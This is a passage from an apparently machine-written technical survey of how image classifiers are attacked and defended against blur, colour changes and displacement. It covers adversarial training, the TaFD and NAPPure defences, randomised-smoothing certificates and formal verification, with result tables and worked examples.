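Training against noise protected Laidlaw and Feizi's network from recolouring, but gave Engstrom and colleagues' networks almost no protection from rotations and shifts.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested this more systematically. They trained copies of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, each copy against one attack at one size. Three of the five attacks added noise, with limits on the L∞, L2 or L1 norm (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The fourth, Elastic, moved pixels with a smoothed flow field. The fifth changed the numbers that the JPEG format stores in place of pixel values. The researchers then tested each network against 32 combinations of attack and size.

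Networks trained on L2 noise did slightly worse under L∞ attacks than networks trained on L∞ noise, but better under all other attacks. Training on large displacements generally raised accuracy under large displacements and lowered it under every other attack.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simplified task. Each artificial image has one informative pixel and many others that are informative only in combination. A classifier that relies on the informative pixel can withstand small noise. But an attacker who may shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions withstands the shift but must rely on the other pixels, which small noise can change all at once. Real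 photographs have more redundancy, so the proof shows how a conflict can arise but not how severe it is in practice.

### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Defenders often don't know which operation an attacker will use. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past ad blockers trained on earlier advertisements. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"). Defenders may train on L∞ and L2 noise, but not on the six test attacks: L1 noise, Elastic, the JPEG attack, artificial fog, artificial snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with wavy stripes. The attacker optimises each attack, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Light optimised snow caused more errors than heavy random snow.

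The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 100 classes. On the scale described earlier, a score of 100 means as robust as networks trained on the attack itself. L2 sizes are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score under L∞ noise | Average score under the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ noise, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
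| L∞ noise, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ noise, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 noise, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, 8/255 and 9.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training on noise therefore also gives considerable protection against other attacks. But raising the perturbation budget in training from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score by 17 points while lowering the average for unseen attacks by about 5. A researcher who tested only L∞ noise would have chosen the network that was worse on average against the unseen attacks. L2 training gave the best protection for the computation it needed. It helped against every attack except fog, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points.

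Some defences protect a model without reducing its accuracy. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image and uses no attack during training, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

In a 2023 version of the benchmark, with Kaufmann as first author, Kang and colleagues designed 18 new attacks. They chose eight attacks for the main test, which now covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and replaced the score with plain accuracy at one medium attack size. A study with human participants checked that images attacked at this size still showed the same thing. Pixelation, the closest of the eight attacks to a blur, averages the colours within square blocks, and the attacker decides how strongly to apply it to each block. The table gives accuracy in percent.

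| Network and training | Unaltered | L∞ noise, 4/255 | Displacement | Pixelation | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ noise of 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 noise of 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, L∞ noise of 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary, with extra data | 87.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 15.5 | 19.2 |

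The last network never classified an image correctly under L∞ noise, yet it did better under displacement and pixelation than any of the noise-trained networks in the table. DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, had the highest average accuracy in the paper's main comparison, at only 27.7%. These networks differ in size and data as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it does show that accuracy under noise is a poor guide to accuracy under other operations.

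### Training on several perturbations

A defender who knows several likely attacks can run all of them on each training image. The outer update uses either the image with the highest loss or the average of the losses. Kang and colleagues used the highest loss for the last row of their table above. Training on two kinds of noise took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the average score by only 0.1. No network trained on both L∞ noise and Elastic scored as well under Elastic as one trained on moderate displacements alone.

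Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, does not need a list of operations. Its inner search looks for the most harmful image within a set LPIPS distance of the original, whatever operation might have produced it. Mild blurs, colour changes and displacements can all fall within this limit, but a ten-degree rotation or a strong blur probably doesn't. The search can also more easily use any change that LPIPS underrates.

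Hsiung and colleagues instead use their composite attack as the inner search, so the network trains on sequences of operations. This covers combinations that separate attacks miss, but the defender must still list the operations. Training on a combination also doesn't guarantee robustness to it, as Jordan and colleagues' results for noise and flow showed.

### Why noise and colour changes pull in different directions

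*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why one network struggles to resist both noise and colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Small noise of L2 length ε can raise the loss by up to ε‖g‖, so resisting noise requires a small gradient.

A small colour change can move the image only in certain directions. For instance, a brightness change shifts all pixels by the same amount. The network is immune to such changes if g is perpendicular to all these directions.

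A useful classifier has to react when the image really changes class, so its gradient can't be zero. Xie and colleagues write this requirement as g·u ≥ C, where g is the gradient, u is a direction that matters for the task and C is a positive number. The shortest gradient that meets it has length C/‖u‖. If the gradient must also be perpendicular to the colour directions, its length is at least C/d, where d is the distance from u to the nearest combination of colour directions. Since d is smaller than ‖u‖ unless u is perpendicular to the colour directions, immunity to colour changes normally requires a longer gradient.

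In a two-pixel image with u = (1, 0), C = 1 and brightness as the only colour change, the shortest gradient is (1, 0), with length 1. With this gradient, adding 0.1 to both pixels raises the loss by 0.1. With the gradient (1, −1), which also meets the requirement, changing the brightness doesn't affect the loss. But this gradient has length 1.41, so noise of the same L2 length can raise the loss by 41% more.

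The argument covers only very small changes and compares ordinary gradients with complete immunity to colour. The two goals can still overlap considerably, because a colour change of a given length is one of the changes available to a noise attacker with the same budget. Shortening the gradient therefore also limits the harm from colour, which fits Laidlaw and Feizi's finding that noise training helps against recolouring. The conflict matters when attackers are allowed much larger changes in colour than in noise, as they usually are.

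### TaFD's frequency split

Xie and colleagues respond by giving the network separate parts for different attacks. Noise puts much of its energy into fine detail, or high frequencies, while colour changes affect mainly low frequencies. In a plot of frequency features from five attacks, the attacks formed separate clusters, whereas most of them overlapped in a plot based on pixels. TaFD uses this difference as follows:

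1. For each attacked training image, measure how much energy lies in low, middle and high frequencies, separately for brightness and colour.
2. Average these measurements for each attack, and put attacks with similar averages into one group.
3. Train a small classifier, the router, to predict the group from the image.
4. At several points in the main network, use learned masks to split the features by frequency. Send the image through a convolution reserved for its group, and add the output of an ordinary convolution that all groups share.

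The main test used two noise attacks and five colour attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. ACE applies an optimised colour filter, and RAMP and MNG are earlier methods for resisting several attacks.

| Defence | Unaltered | L∞ noise, 8/255 | L2 noise, 0.5 | ACE | Average of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
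| Average of the losses | 73.5 | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

RAMP's results illustrate the conflict, since it had the best accuracy under L∞ noise but almost none under the colour filter. TaFD was more balanced, but its accuracy under L∞ noise was only slightly more than half of RAMP's. It had the highest average in five of six combinations of dataset and network. Xie and colleagues emphasise a lead of about 11 points over the strongest competitor, which is the largest of the six differences. The mean difference is about 6 points, and TaFD trailed by 1.9 points on one combination.

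A second test replaced most of the colour attacks with the flow attack stAdv and an attack that searches among realistic images. TaFD had the highest average accuracy in all six combinations, by 4.3 to 10.7 points. Under stAdv alone, however, its ResNet-34 reached 41.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely above the 40.6% achieved by simple averaging of the losses.

Separate convolutions account for more of the improvement than the frequency split does. On CIFAR-100, the method averaged 26.0% without groups, 29.4% with groups but no frequency masks, and 31.9% with both.

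The router is an obvious target, so Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole system and attacked the router and the main network together. The router made many more mistakes, but the main network's accuracy never fell below its level under the standard attack. They give two reasons for this, that a perturbation altered to resemble another group becomes weaker and that the two goals compete during the search. The second reason means that the combined attack may have failed to lower accuracy further only because its search was poor. A better attack might search for a perturbation that exploits a particular wrong route.

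The tests also leave out unforeseen attacks, since TaFD faced only those it had trained on, and none of them was a blur. Each test used one attack at a time, so none combined noise with a colour change in the same image, which would force the router to choose one group for both.

### Why purifiers for noise fail on blur

Purification cleans the image before it is classified and leaves the classifier unchanged. Recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images and so learns which images are plausible. DiffPure adds enough random noise to mask the adversarial pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove all the noise. LM changes the image in small steps to make it more probable according to the model.

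Adversarial training and purification both work well when the original is close to the attacked image, as it is after small noise. But a three-pixel averaging blur turns a white line with cross-section (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into a grey band, (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). A purifier allowed to make changes large enough to restore the line can also turn the band into a line in a different place or into two lines. If it is allowed only small changes, it can't remove the blur.

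A purifier that assumes this particular blur can rule out a line at the second pixel, because the blur would have turned that line into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), which doesn't match the blurred image.

### How NAPPure estimates the image and the blur together

The defender usually doesn't know the kernel. NAPPure, the method of Nan and colleagues, assumes that the defender knows the operation T but not its parameters θ, and estimates both θ and the original image x from the attacked image x'. It looks for the pair that minimises

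‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ · φ(θ) + λ₂ · ‖x' − T(x; θ)‖²

The first term measures how plausible the image x is. If the diffusion model's denoiser, D, can recover x from a noisy copy, x resembles the images D was trained on. The second term penalises strong perturbations. For blur, φ is the squared distance between the kernel and the identity kernel. The third term requires the estimated image, once blurred with the estimated kernel, to reproduce the attacked image. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

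In the example, two explanations reproduce the grey band exactly: a sharp line with a three-pixel blur, and a real grey band with no blur. The blur adds a penalty of λ₁ × 0.67, because the squared distance from the blur kernel (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to the no-blur kernel (0, 1, 0) is 0.67. NAPPure selects the sharp line only if its plausibility score under the diffusion model is higher by at least that amount. The method could therefore sharpen a grey band that was really in the scene.

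NAPPure starts with the attacked image and the identity parameter. In each round, it takes one gradient step on the image and one on the parameters. Most of the non-additive tests used 500 rounds, after which the classifier received the estimated image.

For displacement, θ is a flow field, and φ is its squared length. For occlusion, θ consists of a square patch's pattern, position and size, and φ is the size. Nan and colleagues used an imitation network of the kind mentioned earlier for the patch. For noise, if the penalty on θ is constant and the range of θ is wide enough, the noise array can account for any difference from the attacked image, so only the plausibility term matters and the method reduces to LM.

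### Results on blur, occlusion and displacement

The main tests used 512 traffic signs from the German GTSRB collection, each 32 pixels wide. The blur attack adjusted a 5×5 kernel around a uniform average, and the patch covered a fixed 7×7 square in the centre. The noise limit was 24/255, which is high. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Blur | Occlusion | Displacement | Noise |
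|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| LM | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure, operation known | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, one of four operations | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

A purifier can work against one kind of perturbation but not another. LM restored most of the accuracy lost to noise, but did slightly worse than no defence against blur. NAPPure's accuracy on unaltered signs was about 94%, compared with 95% without a defence.

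NAPPure and adversarial training used a separate version for each operation, while DiffPure and LM used one version for all of them. NAPPure-joint, in the last row, is therefore the fairer comparison with the older purifiers. It allows for any of the four operations and estimates how strongly each one contributed. Its accuracy averaged 59.3% over the four attacks, compared with 47.6% for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller (59.7% compared with 57.8%), and NAPPure-joint was slightly less accurate on unaltered images.

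Adversarial training was also stronger on CIFAR-10 than the traffic-sign results suggest. With a patch in the centre, it kept 76.4% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for NAPPure, a difference of two images out of 512. On ImageNet, where the attacker used 15×15 kernels, NAPPure scored 21.5% under blur and DiffPure 20.8%, so knowing the operation made almost no difference. A kernel that wide may remove too much detail for any method to recover, which would follow from the frequency argument.

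When an attacker applied all four operations to the same traffic sign, each at reduced strength, NAPPure-joint kept 54.5% accuracy. A defence that stacked the four operations without estimating a strength for each kept 37.1%, and DiffPure kept 30.0%.

### What the purifier has to know

NAPPure tolerates some uncertainty about the parameters. A version built for 5×5 kernels kept 91.8% accuracy when the attacker used a 3×3 kernel. Nan and colleagues did not test kernels larger than the defender expected. Accuracy under occlusion was 85.2% for a 5×5 patch and 68.0% for a 9×9 patch.

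The weights λ₁ and λ₂ need tuning, which Nan and colleagues did on images attacked in the same way as those the defence would later face. In a displacement test, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% depending on the weights. The method introduced new distortions when λ₁ was too low and left the existing ones in place when it was too high. Running the method for longer can also reduce accuracy, which under occlusion fell from 74.2% after 500 rounds to 60.7% after 1,000.

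Nan and colleagues tested only their four operations, and not others such as a recolouring, a shadow or a maximum with a pattern. A purifier built for blur has no parameter for a change of colour. If the recoloured picture is plausible under the diffusion model, nothing in the method would correct it. NAPPure-joint could represent the recolouring as noise, but its penalty grows with the square of the change. The penalty for brightening a whole 32×32 image by 0.1 would be about ten times that for noise that changes every value by 8/255. An attacker who knows which operations the purifier models could choose a different one.

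It is also unclear how well NAPPure withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Nan and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box for each defence, but their formula for the attack omits the purifier and maximises only the classifier's loss on the altered image. They also don't explain how the attacker obtained gradients through hundreds of rounds of purification with fresh random noise. These gradients are difficult to compute, though an attacker could approximate them or average over many runs. A filter can seem effective until the attacker takes it into account, as Xiao and colleagues found with simple averaging.

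## Proving robustness to these operations

A defence that survives one attack may still fail against a better search, as happened with the Wasserstein defences. A certificate rules out harmful perturbations of one image within one budget. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of robustness, and certified accuracy is a lower one, since a proof can fail on an image that no attacker could exploit.

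### Why certificates for noise miss blur

A certificate for additive noise covers a blur only if the difference between the blurred and original images is within the certified norm bound. Averaging three adjacent pixels across a sharp edge between black and white changes values by a third of the full range, more than ten times the common L∞ budget. In a CIFAR-10-sized picture that is black on the left half and white on the right, this blur changes 192 values by that amount, so the difference has an L2 length of √192/3, or about 4.6, compared with a budget of 0.5. Certificates at these budgets would cover only a mixture of roughly 90% original and 10% blurred image, a change hardly anyone would notice.

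The change to a photograph without sharp edges might fit within the budget, but most photographs have some. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) therefore certifies robustness over a range of the operation's parameters instead of a range of pixel values.

### Voting over random parameters

TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) extends randomised smoothing. In the original method, the defender adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. In TSS, the defender applies an operation with random parameters instead of adding noise.

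Suppose the defender changes the brightness by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An attacker who has already brightened the image by 0.2 has merely shifted all these random amounts by 0.2. If the shift is small compared with σ, the shifted distribution largely overlaps the original one and the vote can't change much. When the right class receives at least a share p of the votes, its majority is safe against any brightness change smaller than

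σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.38.

Blur doesn't seem to fit this scheme, because it adds no fixed amount to any pixel. But Li and colleagues use the fact that two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to a single Gaussian blur whose variance σ² is the sum of the two variances:

T(T(x; α); β) = T(x; α + β)

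Here α and β are variances. For example, the roughly Gaussian kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) has a variance of 1/2, and applying it twice gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16, which has a variance of 1. Gaussian blur is thus additive in its parameter, although it is non-additive in the pixels. Plain averages have no such rule for their width, since applying the three-pixel average twice gives (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9, which is not a plain average of any width.

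Since a variance can't be negative, a normal distribution is a poor choice for the random blurs. Li and colleagues consider several alternatives and find that an exponential distribution generally gives the largest certificates. The limit for this distribution takes only a few steps to derive:

1. The defender draws random variances from an exponential distribution with mean m, and the classifier is wrong on at most a share 1 − p of the blurred copies.
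2. The attacker blurs the image with variance α, which adds α to every variance in the vote.
3. Total variances below α no longer occur, and each one above α becomes e^(α/m) times as frequent as before.
4. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most (1 − p) · e^(α/m).
5. The right answer keeps its majority while this is below one half, so the certificate covers every α below m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

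With m = 4 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers variances up to 6.4, or a σ of about 2.5 pixels.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. It is also statistical, because the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If 1,000 randomly blurred copies all get the right label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With m = 4, this certifies variances up to about 17. Each image therefore needs many runs of the network, although the method works with a network of any size or design. The addition rule also assumes ideal Gaussian kernels, whereas software cuts kernels off at some width and rounds the results. A certificate for Gaussian blur doesn't cover motion blur.

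### Which operations combine into one

Li and colleagues call an operation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with other parameters. For every α there must be a function γ such that

T(T(x; α); β) = T(x; γ(β)) for all images x and all β

The function γ must also be continuously differentiable, give different results for different β, and have a non-vanishing Jacobian, which roughly means that small changes in β always change the result. These conditions let the defender calculate how the attack changes the distribution of the random parameters.

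Changing contrast and brightness together is resolvable but not additive, because a later change in contrast also rescales the earlier change in brightness. The formula leaves out clipping, which would break this resolvability. For example, brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 and then darkening it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.9 if values are clipped at 1.

Li and colleagues don't list dilation or the maximum with a pattern among their resolvable operations. The definition is easy to apply to both, but the results below are derivations that nobody seems to have tested.

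Two maxima in a row are equivalent to a single maximum:

max(max(x, m₁), m₂) = max(x, max(m₁, m₂))

The combination rule is γ(m₂) = max(m₁, m₂), which fails the other conditions. If m₁ is 0.4, then m₂ values of 0.1 and 0.2 both give 0.4, and small changes to either value do not change the result.

A simpler argument still gives a certificate for flat patterns. Suppose the defender draws the levels of the flat patterns uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5. If an attacker has already taken the maximum with a flat pattern of level a, only votes with a drawn level below a are affected, a share of a/0.5, because a higher level hides the attack. If 90% of votes were right before the attack, the majority remains correct as long as fewer than 40% of votes change, so the certificate holds for any a below 0.2.

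This argument fails for patterns with many independent values. Suppose the attacker raises 100 positions, and the defender's random value at each one has a 1% chance of being lower than the attacker's. At least one position then differs in 63% of the votes, so the guarantee is lost.

Two dilations combine into one whose window is the Minkowski sum of their windows, which is the set of all sums of an offset from one window and an offset from the other. Combining {−1, 0, 1} with itself or with {−1, 1} gives the same window, {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, so dilation with arbitrary windows isn't resolvable either.

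Square windows work better because their half-widths add up. A 3×3 window has a half-width of 1, and applying two in a row is equivalent to applying one 5×5 window, which has a half-width of 2. The defender could draw half-widths of 0, 1, 2 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each unit of half-width the attacker adds then at most doubles the share of wrong votes. If that share starts at 10%, it is at most 20% after a 3×3 dilation and 40% after a 5×5 one, so the certificate covers both.

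For small windows, the defender can check every possible image instead of relying on a vote. Windows that fit in a 3×3 square and include its centre can produce at most 511 images from an original. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, it has an exact certificate for that original.

| Operation | Effect of applying it twice | Resolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | One blur, with the variances added | Yes |
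| Brightness | One change, with the amounts added | Yes, without clipping |
| Contrast and brightness | One change, with recalculated settings | Yes, without clipping |
| Maximum with a pattern | One maximum, with the larger pattern value at each position | No |
| Dilation with any window | One dilation, with the Minkowski sum of the windows | No |
| Dilation with a square window | One dilation, with the half-widths added | In whole numbers only |
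| Rotation | Almost, but not exactly, one rotation | No |

### Rotations and irregular blurs

Rotating a photograph by 15 degrees twice differs slightly from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Li and colleagues therefore return to additive noise. They rotate the image by many closely spaced angles and use ordinary randomised smoothing to certify a small L2 ball around each result. They then compute an upper limit on the distance between the image at any other angle and the nearest of these results. If that limit is smaller than the certified radius, the balls cover every angle in the range. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

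The same approach works for other operations whose output pixels change continuously with their parameters. Taking the maximum of an image and a flat pattern is one such operation, since raising the pattern's level by 0.01 changes no pixel by more than 0.01.

For zoom blur, defocus blur and pixelation, there is no convenient formula to analyse. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the operation in the form

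T(x; θ) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x))

F₁ encodes the parameters, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the altered image. The parameters now act additively, but on the code rather than the pixels. The defender draws random parameters as before and also adds random noise to the code.

The remaining difficulty is that the defender receives the finished picture y, not the code behind it, and must encode y again. Hao and colleagues therefore divide the certified radius by

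M = max √(1 + ‖∂F₂(y)/∂ξ − ∂F₁(θ)/∂θ‖²)

where ξ stands for the attacker's parameters. The difference inside the norm is zero if the new code changes with ξ exactly as F₁ changes with θ, and the certificate then keeps its full radius. If the norm of the difference is 1, M is 1.41 and the radius shrinks by 29%.

The proof is about the imitation, so it holds for the real blur only if the two are close enough. Hao and colleagues derive a limit on the effect of the approximation error and conclude that this effect is negligible in practice.

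### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) uses one procedure for resolvable operations and their combinations instead of deriving a new formula for each. It bounds how fast the vote can change as the parameters change, then adds up this bound along a path from the parameters that leave the image unchanged to the attacker's parameters. It estimates the bound from random samples and interpolates between grid points, so the certificate also depends on the accuracy of these approximations.

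The table gives their comparison of certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, for a ResNet-50. A dash means the method doesn't certify the operation for that range.

| Operation and range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, −0.4 to 0.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Contrast, factor of 0.6 to 1.4 | 68 | – | 67 |
| Gaussian blur, parameter of 1 to 4 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Translation, up to 56 pixels each way | 49 | 28 | 45 |

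General Lipschitz thus improves on TSS for translation but not for blur. If the blur parameter is the variance, as Li and colleagues define it, the strongest certified blur has a σ of two pixels, which is mild for an ImageNet photograph. By comparison, Zhao and Li's attack started at a σ of 10 in a 9×9 window.

### Bounding what the network can output

Formal verification uses the network's internal calculations instead of a vote. The verifier starts with the range of allowed inputs and calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If these bounds guarantee that the true class always has the highest score, the network is proven robust for that image, with no statistical uncertainty. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier can split the range into smaller parts and examine each one. It may also find a counterexample, an allowed input that the network misclassifies.

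This method suits blur because the image under test is fixed, so each blurred pixel is a linear function of the kernel weights. A verifier can therefore treat the blur as an extra layer in front of the network that takes the kernel's parameters as input.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a single parameter z, which mixes the original image x with a fully blurred version x_P:

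x'(z) = x + z · (x_P − x), with z between 0 and 1

For the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) and the three-pixel average, this gives (0.2, 0.2 + 0.2z, 0.8 − 0.2z, 0.8). A unit that adds the two middle pixels always outputs 1.0, because one rises by as much as the other falls. A verifier that tracks only the range of each pixel separately, from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, has to allow any sum from 0.8 to 1.2.

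The box between the erosion and the dilation is looser still. It lets each middle pixel range from 0.2 to 0.8, so their sum can range from 0.4 to 1.6. A method from 2022 used this box to cover all blur kernels of a given size. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method, and it certified no images on any of their four sets of networks, even for 3×3 kernels. In most cases the verifier found a counterexample in the box, though not necessarily one that a single blur kernel can produce.

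DeepCert, a tool from 2021, also encoded blur. But according to Brückner and Lomuscio, it formally verified robustness only to haze and relied on ordinary testing for blur and contrast.

Their own method works on much larger networks. The table shows how many of 50 CIFAR-10 images it certified for a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, at every strength from no change to the full kernel.

| Kernel width in pixels | Average blur | Motion blur at 0° | Motion blur at 45° | Sharpening |
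|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 40 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 43 |
| 7 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every other image, so it decided every case. Nine pixels is more than a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image's width, so many of the failures at that size may come from lost detail. But the network also failed on four of the 50 images when the blur was at most a fifth of the way to a 3×3 average.

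The direction of motion blur can greatly affect how many cases the verifier certifies. On MNIST, with nine-pixel kernels at full strength, it certified 36 of 45 cases for motion at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees. Averaging the results over all directions would hide this weakness.

The ResNet-18 runs took roughly one to five minutes per image. Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel size and strength affected the results much more than network size did. Their largest network is still far smaller than the 30-billion-parameter vision-language model that Saxena and colleagues tested.

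Each of these proofs covers only mixtures of one image with one blurred version of it. It does not cover motion blur at another angle or even a narrower average, because mixing the original with a nine-pixel average never produces a five-pixel average.

### Letting the kernel weights vary separately

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper by Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, gives every kernel weight its own interval, so one proof can cover, for example, motion blur at all angles from 0 to 45 degrees. Their tool, VeriDou, can also cover blur combined with independent noise of up to 0.04 on each pixel.

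They ran 14,340 verification problems on networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The table gives the results of one verifier on 300 problems with motion blur at 0 degrees.

| Allowed changes | Proven robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel at varying strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Separate intervals for the weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
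| Separate intervals and noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

Duong and colleagues conclude that the simpler tests overstate robustness. However, some of the additional counterexamples may not be blurs, because the weights don't have to sum to one. In their example for angles from 0 to 45 degrees, 11 weights can each be as large as 1/5, so their sum can reach 2.2, which would more than double the brightness of a uniform area.

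Duong, Le and Nguyen warn in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* that separate variables can produce spurious solutions. They instead control each perturbation with a single strength parameter. With this restriction, verifiers solved 78% of 5,508 problems involving images, audio and health data within 60 seconds each.

Without the constraint that the weights sum to one, a proof for the larger set of kernels still holds for every true blur in it, but a counterexample disproves robustness to blur only if its kernel's weights sum to one. A verifier could enforce the constraint by setting the centre weight to one minus the sum of the others. For a 3×3 kernel whose eight outer weights each range from 0 to 1/9, every combination would then be a valid blur. Brückner and Lomuscio's method allows several parameters, but their experiments used only one.

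### Verifying maxima

Existing verifiers can also be applied to maxima with a pattern, although there seem to be no published results. If the attacker can choose each pattern value freely up to a limit Mᵢ, the altered pixel can take any value from xᵢ to max(xᵢ, Mᵢ). Standard verifiers accept a list of such intervals as input. The proof is harder to obtain than for a one-parameter blur, because every pixel varies independently.

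When one parameter controls the whole pattern, the verifier can keep the pixels linked by using

max(x, m) = x + ReLU(m − x)

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, so verifiers handle it well. Duong, Le and Nguyen use a similar trick to rewrite absolute values.

### Camera movement

Verification is also beginning to cover camera movements. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a camera in an indoor scene moves forwards or turns by a tiny amount. The networks are small convolutional networks with four or six layers, the last fully connected, and classify 32×56-pixel images into 20 classes. The benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. It therefore omits how the pixel values change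 together, as the erosion–dilation box does for blur.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) keeps more of this information. It derives a formula for how the camera's position determines each pixel value, then bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the camera's movement. The paper reports that the method exposed practical weaknesses to camera motion in a classifier for airport runways.
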